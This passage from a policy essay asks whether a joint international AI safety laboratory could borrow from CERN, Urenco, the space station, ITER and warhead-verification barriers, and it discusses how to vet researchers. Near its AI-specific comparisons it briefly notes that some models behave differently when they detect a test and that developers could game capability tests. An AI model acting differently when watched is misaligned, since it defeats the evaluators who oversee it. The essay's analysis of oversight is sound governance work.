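At CERN's 25th anniversary in 1979, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Casimir said he favoured supporting high-energy physics, CERN's subject, provided that the physicists could promise that it would yield no applicable results for the next 25 years. He added that he meant this seriously.

No branch of AI safety could make such a promise, because researchers want developers to apply their findings to the next model, as some developers did with the instruction to "think step by step". Frazier likewise argues that the path from particle collisions to a weapon is very long, if it exists at all, whereas many national security experts already want AI in their country's defence strategy.

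But a finding can be safe to publish even if people can use it immediately. This is true of most of the work Thurnherr and Bucknall and colleagues considered easiest to share, such as incident definitions and risk-management procedures. A joint laboratory could also work openly on the statistics of testing, such as how many attempts a model needs before its score is reliable. Verification research would even benefit from openness, because states that distrust each other will want to inspect any method for checking each other's claims.

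Interpretability is a less certain candidate. A laboratory that studied only old open-weight models would have no company secrets to guard, but its findings might still apply to newer models. It could accept that risk when studying basic questions and exclude research on how models refuse dangerous requests.

Members of such a laboratory would agree to exclude unreleased frontier models, as reactors were excluded in 1950. They would also exclude elicitation methods, tests of weapons-related knowledge and searches for new jailbreaks. The laboratory could then plausibly admit researchers from almost anywhere and publish everything.

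The exclusions would be a greater loss for an AI safety laboratory than they were for CERN, which could still give particle physicists the accelerator they wanted. Governments that pay for AI safety research mostly want to know what the newest models can do, and an open laboratory couldn't tell them. They would have to test those models in national programmes, much as CERN's members kept their reactor and weapons work national. The joint laboratory could still improve that testing by giving every country better statistical methods and software.

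An AI laboratory would also need a rule for unexpectedly dangerous results. Suppose a team studying an old open model finds a simple change that disables the safeguards of every model in the same family. Under CERN's publication rule, the team would eventually have to release the result. The Convention sets no deadline, so the team could wait while companies repaired the models they control, but waiting would not fix the open copies. The founders of an AI laboratory should therefore write an exception into the charter at the start, because adding one later might require every member's consent, as it would at CERN. The exception should be narrow, because a laboratory that kept dangerous findings and continued to work on them would soon have to guard secrets and vet staff. The laboratory could instead stop the project and pass the result to the affected developers and to every member's AI safety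 institute.

### Were CERN's origins too particular to copy?

Frazier thinks CERN owed its success to conditions that no longer exist. Enthusiasm for international institutions was unusually high after the war. The founding members were near neighbours with similar values and agreed on what the laboratory was for. Several of them closed national physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN, and they accepted that their contributions would not guarantee them an equal share of its spending. Frazier doubts that governments would do the same for AI, because so many of them want to lead the field. Even Seifert, who wants a CERN for AI, calls CERN an outlier in diplomatic success, though he admits that his essay is loosely sourced.

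Frazier prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which experts review existing research and governments agree on a summary. Such a body needs much less money and few secrets. The International AI Safety Report already does something similar for AI. But reviewers can only assess research that someone else has done and published, so they can't fill gaps in that research as a laboratory might.

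These objections apply more to a large laboratory at the centre of AI development than to a modest one with a carefully limited subject. CERN's founders started with nuclear physics, about the most sensitive subject of their time, and separated out a part that rivals could share. AI researchers could attempt a similar separation without a postwar mood or a group of friendly neighbouring countries.

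They would still need the consent of the leading power, the United States, and CERN's history is more encouraging on this point. The United States accepted CERN partly because American laboratories could make good use of whatever Europeans published. American AI companies could also make good use of open safety research, which gives the United States a selfish reason to allow it. Chinese companies could read the same papers, which would give China a reason to join and some people in Washington a reason to object.

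## How have joint organisations protected knowledge that could make weapons?

CERN's founders left the sensitive parts of nuclear physics to national programmes. Governments that wanted to enrich uranium together or check each other's warheads could not do this, because their work involved the sensitive technology itself. They had to decide what each partner could see and prevent it from seeing more.

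### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Urenco is a company that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5%, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. Urenco raises this proportion with gas centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. Each machine raises the proportion only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them. A country that can build centrifuges for reactor fuel can also build them for bombs, so their design is closely guarded.

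Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing centrifuges to enrich uranium. In March 1970 they agreed in the Treaty of Almelo to combine their work (the text is in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge*, 1971). They promised to sell enrichment only through joint companies and to offer those companies any new commercial research first. The three countries therefore shared the designs with each other but with no one else.

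A Joint Committee with one representative from each government decides questions of secrecy. It votes unanimously, so any of the three can stop a transfer of information, a licence or an export to another country. The treaty also sets common rules for classified material:

- Each state protects shared secrets as it protects its own, and never below an agreed minimum.
- A state that receives a secret document can't lower its classification without the consent of the state that sent it.
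- A visitor to a restricted area needs clearance from their own government, which must tell the host in writing how long the visit will last and how secret the material may be.
- A state that loses shared secrets, or reasonably suspects that it has, must inform its partners "without delay".

National governments remained responsible for enforcement. Each named an agency to apply the rules on its own territory, and only the state where a leak occurred could investigate and prosecute it. The Joint Committee could ask the agencies for reports but relied on them to check compliance.

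### How Khan obtained the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank.

*The Khan Affair* (2021), which summarises a single file from the British national archives, describes what Khan did over the next three years. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and several more days in a part of the Almelo site known as the "brain box". Staff noticed him carrying a writing pad in the production area. His employers let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. He also asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him.

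His access needed the approval of the three governments because he came from a country outside the treaty, but nobody asked them. The file contains conflicting statements about his clearance. According to one passage, he was cleared only for "restricted" documents and received secret ones through a misunderstanding. According to another, the Dutch had cleared him for secret work without telling the Joint Committee. A security officer later had to retire over that omission.

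Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reported that officials caught Khan in 1975 reading secret documents that he had not been asked to translate. They moved him to other work, and he soon left for Pakistan. A Dutch official told the magazine that Khan had also compiled a list of the plant's suppliers. The list was valuable because Pakistan had little industry and needed to buy parts abroad. Pakistan later ordered 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges.

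A secret Dutch report of July 1979 found that Khan had been able to copy the 4M centrifuge, then an extremely advanced design, according to *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a Dutch history of the plant by Kernenergie in Nederland. In 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. The Dutch courts never punished him. A court sentenced him in his absence to four years for two letters asking a former colleague about components, but an appeals court acquitted him on a technicality, according to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade.

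Germany thus lost a design through a Dutch subcontractor. The three countries had pooled their secrets, so each secret was only as secure as the least secure workplace that held a copy.

Vetting alone might not have prevented the theft. *The Khan Affair* finds no sign in the file that Khan meant to steal anything when he arrived in 1972. India's test of a nuclear device in 1974 gave him, as a Pakistani engineer, a strong new motive, but nobody reviewed his position afterwards. Dutch officials also assumed that a security clearance was enough to give someone access to centrifuge technology, although the clearance system was designed to protect state secrets, not to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

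The partners also learned of the problem very late. In the British parliament, the MP Tam Dalyell accused people in the Netherlands of having kept silent for four years (Hansard (1979)). He argued that a warning might have helped British officials realise why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters, which power centrifuge motors, and might have led them to stop the export. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, replied more cautiously that a confidential Dutch report was examining how far officials had grasped the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard (1980)). But the treaty required only reasonable suspicion, and the Dutch had been suspicious enough in 1975 to take Khan off the project.

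The Joint Committee reviewed the rules in 1979 and judged them "in principle adequate". It decided to monitor them more closely and to have the security authorities in all three countries report to it regularly. This was a fair diagnosis, because the treaty had required almost everything that would have stopped Khan or raised the alarm, but for years the committee had no regular way to check compliance.

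### Centrifuges that the buyer may not open

Urenco's three governments later allowed its technology to be used in other countries without sharing the designs. A treaty with the United States, in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), provided for a joint venture there that would use their process. Another treaty, in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, brought in France so that the French company Areva could also use the technology.

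In plants of this kind, the supplier makes the centrifuges, installs them as closed units and keeps the drawings. The operator connects them to pipes and electricity, feeds in uranium gas and collects the enriched product. It has to know what the machines need and produce, but it doesn't learn how to make the rotor or the bearings, and it agrees not to open the machines. Centrifuges can spin for years without maintenance, so the operator seldom has a legitimate reason to look inside.

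Engineers call this a "black box" arrangement, and it closely resembles black-box access to an AI model. The owner controls who learns the design, while the customer still benefits from the machine. Fewer people and workplaces also hold the secret, which would have helped in Khan's case.

However, a sealed casing can't stop a government that is willing to break its promise. The machines stand on the recipient's territory, where its engineers could cut one open. Supervision and the threat of losing future supplies make this less tempting. The American and French cases were also relatively easy, since both countries were allies that already had nuclear weapons. These cases provide little evidence about how well sealed machines would protect a design from a rival.

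### The space station's rules for data

The International Space Station required former rivals to cooperate. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and members of the European Space Agency signed its governing agreement on 29 January 1998, according to Justice Canada. Rocket and spacecraft technology is useful for missiles, so the partners had good reason to protect their designs. But they also had to share some technical information, because the Russian and American modules have to lock together, exchange power and keep the same crew alive.

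Article 19 of the agreement, which Japan's space agency (JAXA) publishes as *Exchange of Data and Goods*, deals with this by separating kinds of data. Partners normally exchange data about interfaces, integration and safety without restriction. For a docking port, this might include the shape of the ring, the force it can withstand and the voltage across the connection, but a partner doesn't need to know how the other made the metal.

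Sometimes safety does depend on detailed design or manufacturing data. The partner that owns the data must then still transfer it, but may mark it as protected. There are three kinds of marking:

| Reason for the marking | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|
| Export control | Use the data only for its work on the station, and pass it to nobody except its contractors without written permission |
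| Trade secrets | Observe the same limits, which also cover copying |
| Classified information | Protect it at least as well as the sender does; both sides must agree to the transfer beforehand |

The markings let a partner share a document and keep control of it, at least in law. Each government must ensure that its agencies and contractors respect them, even after it leaves the project. No partner has to make a transfer that would break its own laws, so each has the final say over sharing its own technology.

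That exception worried members of Congress, who feared that NASA was not adequately protecting the large amount of technology it had to deliver to its partners. In response, GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, examined NASA's export licences and internal checks. It covered NASA's own conduct because nobody had the power to inspect what a Russian contractor did with a marked drawing.

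Crews from both countries have nonetheless lived on the station since 2000, including after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This is good evidence that rivals can operate one facility while keeping most of their designs to themselves. It is weaker evidence that the markings prevented leaks, since a contractor who misused a drawing would be unlikely to report it.

### ITER's rules for knowledge

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Fusion research is less sensitive than enrichment, and governments declassified most work on ITER's type of reactor in 1958. But some of ITER's materials and equipment have military uses. Tritium, one of its fuels, can also be used to increase the power of nuclear weapons.

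ITER's founding agreement, which is attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), starts from openness. The organisation must publish its scientific results after a reasonable delay, which gives inventors time to obtain patents. CERN has a similar duty to publish, but its members don't expect to profit from particle collisions. ITER's members hope to build a fusion industry, so they also needed rules about who may profit from the work.

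ITER's licensing rules depend on when and where an invention arose. A member that invents something during its work for ITER owns the invention but must give the other members a free, permanent licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer them a licence on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else.

A company that supplies a part to ITER still owns any older know-how it put into the part. If that know-how is a trade secret, ITER may use it to build, run and repair the reactor, but must keep it confidential and pay compensation for any misuse. A member that wants the same technology for its own research has a weaker claim, because the supplier's side only has to do its best to sell that member a licence or more of the same parts. Selling more parts works like the sealed centrifuge, since the buyer gets a working part without the know-how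 to make it.

Under a separate article, members may use what they receive through ITER only for peaceful purposes and may not pass it to outsiders for weapons. They may still use independently developed technology for any purpose. As on the space station, no member has to transfer anything against its own export laws. The ITER Council, which includes all members, sets the policy on preventing the spread of weapons by unanimous decision.

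The agreement therefore leaves national governments to enforce most of these limits, though members can complain to the Council. No well-known leak has seriously tested them. Russia kept delivering components after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so the arrangement has survived at least one severe political crisis, and rules on what members owe when they withdraw give it some further protection. But ITER is many years late, partly because parts made by different members haven't always fit together. A laboratory that divides its work to protect secrets should expect some similar problems.

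### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

The partners in these projects could at least see that a machine worked. Disarmament inspectors have a harder task, because they must confirm facts about an object they are not allowed to examine.

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States and Russia worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on a plan to place their surplus weapons plutonium under permanent international inspection. Some of the plutonium was still in warhead components, whose shape and composition were secret. Converting it all to a harmless form before inspection would have taken decades. But an inspector who took ordinary measurements of the components might learn how to design a warhead, and the IAEA's inspectors include people from many countries without nuclear weapons.

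Thomas Shea, who led the IAEA's side of the project, wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the team considered every method it could find and concluded that each could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The team therefore decided to hide the data behind an information barrier. A detector measures the object inside a closed system, a computer compares the results with limits both sides have agreed on, and the inspector sees only whether the object passed.

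The team agreed on three questions, which Shea sets out in *The Trilateral Initiative*, a later article:

1. Does the object contain plutonium?
2. Is the plutonium suitable for weapons? The test is whether it has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
3. Does the plutonium weigh more than an agreed minimum?

The questions omit a lot, so a lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass even if it had never been in a warhead. The team considered checking that an object was a warhead component, but that would have required more revealing measurements and posed a much greater security risk. The two governments gave up some certainty to protect more of the design.

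Russian engineers later built a device of this kind at Sarov, a nuclear weapons centre, and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the device gave the correct result for every sample. A 3.5-kilogram sample with a plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 ratio of 0.07 produced green lights for the presence of plutonium, its weight and its isotope ratio. A 1-kilogram sample with a ratio of 0.25 produced a green light for the presence of plutonium but red lights for weight, where the minimum was 2 kilograms, and for isotope ratio. The device also shut down, as intended, when someone opened the door to its electronics during a secret measurement.

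The Americans were not allowed into the room, so they followed events by telephone from elsewhere on the site and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the Russian operators to wave at the camera at particular moments. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. At one point they chose which sample the Russians would measure next.

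### Why both sides must trust the device

These precautions showed that the measurements had taken place, but they could not prove that the lights showed the true results. A Russian inspector made this point on a visit to the United States in the early 2000s, after his hosts had used a green light to confirm that some weapon components were real. He said the test proved only that the Americans had a green light and a battery, according to Alexander Glaser, a Princeton researcher quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019).

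The host needs to be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets, for example through a hidden transmitter or a fault that displays the raw data. The inspector needs to be sure that it has no hidden switch that turns the light green on command. Whichever side builds the device could cheat the other, so each would like to take it apart. But once the device has measured a warhead, its memory may contain secrets, and the host won't let the inspector open it.

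The Trilateral Initiative gave priority to the host, which would build the device on its own territory and certify it. Shea called the inspector's side of the problem the IAEA's most challenging task. The team favoured having the host build several identical copies. Inspectors would take one away to examine and seal the rest until they needed them. A host that had tampered with the copies would then risk being caught, if the inspectors could recognise tampering.

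In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, to make tampering easier to recognise. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, few enough for experts to check each one, while a modern processor has billions. The chip also dates from the 1970s, before anyone had imagined this kind of warhead inspection, so it is unlikely that someone hid a flaw in it to defeat one.

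Their device compares an object with a trusted reference, such as a warhead that inspectors have picked at random from a missile. It counts the gamma rays from each object in 12 energy ranges and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count from the new object in range i and Tᵢ is the count from the reference. If the reference gave 10,000 counts in one range and the new object gives 10,200, that range adds 200² / 10,000 = 4 to the total. A low total means that the objects match, and the two sides negotiate in advance how low it must be. The prototype could detect subtle differences in two to three minutes, although Kütt and Glaser tested it on ordinary radioactive sources and not on warheads. The method also has a drawback of its own, since somebody has to store the reference data, which are secret.

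Information barriers have a mixed record. The Trilateral Initiative's working group reported in 2002 that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent inspections. Shea mostly blames politics for the governments stopping, because the incoming Bush and Putin administrations were less interested and a separate plutonium agreement had drawn attention away. Kütt and Glaser are more sceptical of the technology, and write that after thirty years of research no device had satisfied both host and inspector. Shea's account explains why the governments stopped when they did, but Kütt and Glaser's is the better guide to whether the technology was ready. The working group had a promising design, but the hardware was not yet trusted.

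### Where the pattern fits AI

All these arrangements except the original Treaty of Almelo gave partners something useful while the owner kept the design to itself. Each has a rough equivalent in a joint laboratory.

| Arrangement | What partners received | What the owner kept | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Almelo | Complete designs | Nothing | Every member holds a copy of the model weights |
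| Sealed centrifuges | A working machine | Design and manufacturing methods | Researchers use a model on computers its owner controls |
| Space station | Interface and safety data | Most design data | Members share test formats and warnings about hazards |
| ITER | Results, licences and parts | Suppliers' trade secrets | The laboratory publishes findings while companies keep their training methods |
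| Information barrier | Pass or fail | The measurements | Members learn only whether a model crosses a danger threshold |

The space station's approach is the easiest to copy. Members could agree on how to describe a test, report an incident or connect testing software to a model without revealing how anyone trains models. They could also adopt the station's three markings, so that a company could lend the laboratory a sensitive document under written conditions. The default of sharing safety data freely would need more care, because a warning about a flaw in a model's safeguards may contain the instructions for exploiting it, whereas a warning about a faulty valve on the station is of little use to a missile designer.

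An information barrier would suit some AI tests. In the earlier example, a new elicitation method let a model solve 30 of 50 hacking exercises. Suppose governments had set the danger threshold at 25. The developer could run the test on its own computers and release only the word "fail". Other members would learn that the model was dangerous without seeing the score, the exercises or the method.

Trust would be at least as hard to establish as it was for warheads. The developer might substitute a weaker model, much as a country hosting a warhead inspection might rig the device to show a green light. The developer would also worry that the laboratory's software could copy the weights. The laboratory would have to keep its exercises secret, because a developer that saw them could train the model to fail them. In the Trilateral Initiative, by contrast, both sides knew exactly what the device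 was testing.

Kütt and Glaser's remedy does not work well for frontier AI models either. Their old computer can be simple because the warhead emits radiation by itself and the detector picks it up directly. A frontier model has to be run on thousands of modern chips, each with billions of transistors, and a simple device connected to them could only display what they sent it.

Plutonium is much easier to measure consistently than an AI model's capabilities, because its composition changes slowly and it can't react to an inspector. A model's score depends on how skilfully the testers instruct it, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A pass in March could be wrong by June because someone had found a better testing method, so members would need to repeat tests and renegotiate thresholds far more often than the nuclear powers expected to.

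Sealed machines offer AI companies weaker protection than they offer Urenco. A customer can study enriched uranium for years without learning how to build a centrifuge. A model's answers are more revealing, because a rival can use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. But the model's owner can keep the machine at home and let researchers connect to it, while Urenco's customers need the centrifuges in their own plants.

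A complete theft of model weights would also be harder to contain. Even with Khan's drawings, Pakistan needed foreign parts and years of engineering to build a bomb, which gave other countries time to intervene. Someone who steals model weights needs only enough computing power to run them. Export controls on chips may slow a thief who wants to serve millions of users, but they would do much less to stop a small group that needs to run only one copy. A joint laboratory would therefore have less time to respond to a theft, and would need a duty like Urenco's to report suspicions immediately.

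AI safety researchers also need more detailed answers than warhead inspectors, for whom a pass-or-fail result is enough. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, researchers have to find out why, and may need to examine its internal activity, its training and the transcripts of what it did. Governments could use pass-or-fail tests to check whether a developer had kept a promise, but the people repairing the model would need permission to see much more.

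## Who decides which researchers may enter a joint laboratory?

Abdul Qadeer Khan gained access to Urenco's secrets partly because nobody asked the three governments behind the company to approve him. A joint AI laboratory would have to decide every week whether to let new researchers study sensitive models. Its members would need to agree in advance on who makes these decisions.

The laboratory or the host state could decide who may enter, or each member could decide for its own nationals. Members can also agree to accept each other's clearances, an arrangement called mutual recognition.

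### Trusting a university or another government

CERN leaves most of the choice to scientists. A typical user is employed by a university at home, joins an experiment through that university and registers with CERN, which doesn't investigate the user's loyalties. This arrangement suits a laboratory that publishes everything, and would suit any part of an AI laboratory that did too. It would be reckless for a team working with unreleased models, because a university can judge whether a researcher is competent but seldom knows whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited them.

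The European Union shares classified information among 27 governments. Under security rules that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2013, officials can read material marked confidential or higher only if they have a security clearance, have been briefed on their duties and have a "need to know", meaning their work requires that material. The official's home country carries out the security investigation, and the EU institution then decides whether to grant access.

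The home country is usually best placed to investigate a researcher, since it has the police records and can interview former colleagues, but the other 26 countries have to trust its work. Mutual recognition, which Urenco's partners used for visitors to each other's restricted areas, avoids a second investigation but still requires that trust.

### Klaus Fuchs

The best-known failure of this kind involved Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941, when he was a candidate for secret nuclear work at Birmingham University, the security service MI5 asked the local chief constable whether Fuchs's politics had attracted attention. The chief constable said they hadn't and that Fuchs's professor vouched for him. Fuchs received his clearance that year, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history of the case.

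Two years later Fuchs went to the United States with a group of British scientists to work on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, accepted him on British officials' assurance that their security service had cleared the whole group. The Americans then gave the visitors extensive access. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists three members of the British mission who led research groups there. Fuchs worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb and passed what he learned to the Soviet Union.

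The Americans relied on Britain again in 1947, when Fuchs was due to return for a visit. A British office in Washington requested clearance on 22 October, and the US Atomic Energy Commission granted it on 7 November. Intercepted Soviet messages exposed him. British police arrested him in February 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

The Fuchs case is better evidence against accepting a bare assurance than for having the United States do its own vetting. American vetting also missed Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two Americans who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. Groves learned that Britain had cleared Fuchs, but not how little it had checked. A joint laboratory could require the home state to report what it checked, when it did so and what doubts it had, and let other members ask questions before they accept the result.

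Fuchs is also a difficult case for rules based on nationality. He had become a British citizen, so a ban on Soviet citizens wouldn't have affected him.

### When the host state decides

At the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, the host state alone decides which researchers may enter. The laboratories include nuclear weapons centres and house large scientific instruments that researchers from around the world use.

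The strictest rule covers the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. A law that took effect in April 2025 bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their non-public areas. It exempts people who are also US citizens or permanent residents, according to *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose 2024), published shortly before Congress passed the law. The government can also grant individual waivers. In *Protecting American Innovation* (Ison 2026), a senior department official testified to Congress that everyone the law covered at the three laboratories had lost access except for three people with waivers.

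The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order dated 31 March, sets the rules for the other laboratories. These rules depend on a person's birthplace and employer as well as citizenship. The department classes China and Russia as "countries of risk", and it treats anyone born in such a country, or working for an institution based there, as one of its nationals. US citizens are exempt, wherever they come from.

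| Researcher | Weapons laboratories | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese or Russian citizen | Barred without a waiver | Checks before entry; an under secretary must also approve most work in restricted fields |
| Iranian or North Korean citizen | Barred without a waiver | The energy secretary or a top deputy must approve |
| Canadian citizen born in China | Not barred by citizenship, but reviewed as a Chinese national | Same treatment as a Chinese citizen |
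| US citizen born in China | Exempt from these rules | Exempt from these rules |

Permanent residents of the United States face lighter rules in some of these cases. For example, an Iranian with a green card can usually get approval from the laboratory or its local federal office.

The Science and Technology Risk Matrix lists the unclassified fields that are restricted, including artificial intelligence, according to Ison. For restricted work, the laboratory must explain how admitting a researcher from a country of risk would benefit the United States, and intelligence officers must carry out an enhanced check. Having to show a benefit to the United States would be awkward for a joint laboratory, which is supposed to benefit all its members.

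The order makes two exemptions for international science. Researchers who come to a non-weapons laboratory to use a shared instrument, such as an X-ray source, avoid the extra review for restricted fields. Countries that formally belong to a project under a government agreement can receive the information that the project generates and has agreed to share. One such project is the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment, which will send particles from Illinois to detectors in South Dakota. The second exemption comes close to what an AI laboratory would need, but it covers only information, so a scientist who wants to enter the site still goes through the normal procedure.

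Only US citizens may approve access or use the database that records the requests, so other governments have no vote on who enters. Admission to one laboratory doesn't guarantee admission to another, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). The lab asks hosts to apply 60 days ahead for people from sensitive countries. Since 1 September 2026, it has also had to submit the details of visitors from all other countries, a step it expects to take about 21 days.

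A joint laboratory in the United States would therefore need its own treaty rules on entry. The order sets a precedent by exempting International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. The United States accepted that an international inspection system couldn't work if one government chose the inspectors.

### The campaign for a wider ban

Some members of Congress want to extend the ban on researchers from rival states to all 17 Department of Energy laboratories. In January 2026, eleven senators argued that vetting Chinese researchers can't work (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). They wrote that the department's counterintelligence staff can't check so many applicants, that China hides people's links to the Communist Party, and that the Chinese state can force even a sincere scientist to hand over what they know. The department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals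 in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents.

Coercion is the most serious of these worries, because someone may threaten a researcher's parents after the background check is done. But it is as much a reason to limit what researchers can access as to exclude them, and it also applies to some American citizens with relatives in China, whom the proposed ban wouldn't cover.

The senators' preferred bill, the GATE Act, would bar Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban nationals from every laboratory unless the energy secretary decided that the benefits of admitting someone outweighed the risks (Washington Free Beacon, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, 2026). Democrats were holding up the bill in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Senator Mike Lee's office (*Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves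 in American Labs*, 2026).

Ison told Congress that blanket bans could harm American science and that the strictest controls should apply where the risk is highest. Graham (2026) reported in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* that the White House's August 2026 science strategy also aims to attract and keep leading foreign researchers in fields critical to national security.

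A laboratory could also judge applicants by their institutions. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's university research, announced in July 2026 that it would bar its projects from working with listed institutions, most prominently Chinese ones, and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). A Chinese citizen at a university in Toronto could pass this test, while a German employed by a listed institute in China would fail. The test is fairer to individuals and targets the demands an organisation makes on its staff, but it would miss a spy who avoided working for listed institutions. In December, research groups were still pressing the foundation to revise its security rules (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*).

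### Confusion at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US government's institute for testing AI models, added a risk matrix to its security framework in 2025. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), a local news site near one of NIST's campuses, reports that the matrix treats joint research or affiliation with universities and military bodies in seven countries as a sign of high risk. The countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

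Early in 2026, managers at NIST began telling foreign researchers that they could stay for no more than three years, including time they had already spent there. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported that reviews would start with people from "high-risk" countries and finish by the end of the year with those from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These four countries are America's closest intelligence partners, but their long history of sharing secrets with the United States would not have exempted their citizens.

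NIST gave its staff nothing in writing until 6 March, when its acting director said in an email that there was no ban on any country and no time limit. But Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that NIST had not restored the contracts it had already shortened and was still reviewing its security rules. Some foreign researchers were leaving anyway, and a quantum computing company that used NIST's facilities said it would leave Colorado.

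The episode shows how quickly a host state can unsettle a laboratory without passing a law. It doesn't establish that the AI testing institute lost anyone, because most of the affected researchers in these reports worked on quantum physics and precision measurement. NIST's focus on foreigners also leaves domestic associates less closely checked. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that NIST asked them for fewer disclosures and lacked information on whether they took part in foreign recruitment programmes.

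### What suspicion costs

Evidence on the harm suspicion can do comes mainly from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. The programme was meant to fight economic espionage, but the department also used it to prosecute academics for failing to disclose links to China.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for them. The survey took place after the programme began, so it can't show how the same people felt before, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply. The team also tracked researchers' addresses across more than 200 million papers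 and found a steady rise in moves from the United States back to China. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because Chinese universities were improving and offering generous jobs.

A second study, *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), had a better comparison group. It examined the publications of more than 100,000 American life scientists around the time that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began investigating foreign ties. It compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2018 the first group became less productive relative to the second, particularly on measures that took citations into account. The comparison rules out causes that affected all international collaborators equally, but other tensions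 with China could have contributed.

Neither study covers AI researchers specifically, but the harm could be greater in their field because so many of them come from China. The think tank MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* looked at researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those it considered top-tier, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. Among those working at American institutions, the shares were 38% and 37%. Most seem to want to stay. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that 87 of 100 top Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still working in the United States.

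These figures are a few years old, and a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. But a laboratory that excluded everyone of Chinese origin would lose a large part of its potential staff, and many of those researchers would take their skills to other employers, including Chinese ones.

That drawback has to be weighed against a real threat. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had failed to keep pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, Defense One, 2026). That same month, soon after a US order on access to AI models that also covered foreign employees, Khawam and Schnabel argued in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) that AI companies could protect national security and keep recruiting abroad if they vetted people according to risk.

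### What good vetting can achieve

To illustrate how far vetting could help, suppose that 1,000 researchers apply to a joint laboratory and 2 of them are hostile agents. Suppose also that vetting catches 80% of agents and wrongly rejects 5% of innocent applicants. Nobody knows the real success rate of vetting, because nobody can count the spies who were never found.

The laboratory would refuse about 50 of the 998 innocent people (5%). On average, it would catch 1.6 agents and admit 0.4. About 97% of the people it refused would be innocent, so it should treat refusals as a precaution and allow appeals. Employers and other governments should not treat a refusal as evidence of spying.

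The laboratory admits an average of 0.4 agents from a group of applicants like this one. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of catching both agents is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so at least one gets in 36% of the time. After five such groups, the chance that the laboratory has admitted at least one agent rises to about 89%.

It could vet more strictly. Suppose a tougher process catches 95% of agents but wrongly rejects 20% of innocent applicants.

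| Result for 1,000 applicants | Original vetting | Stricter vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people refused | 50 | 200 |
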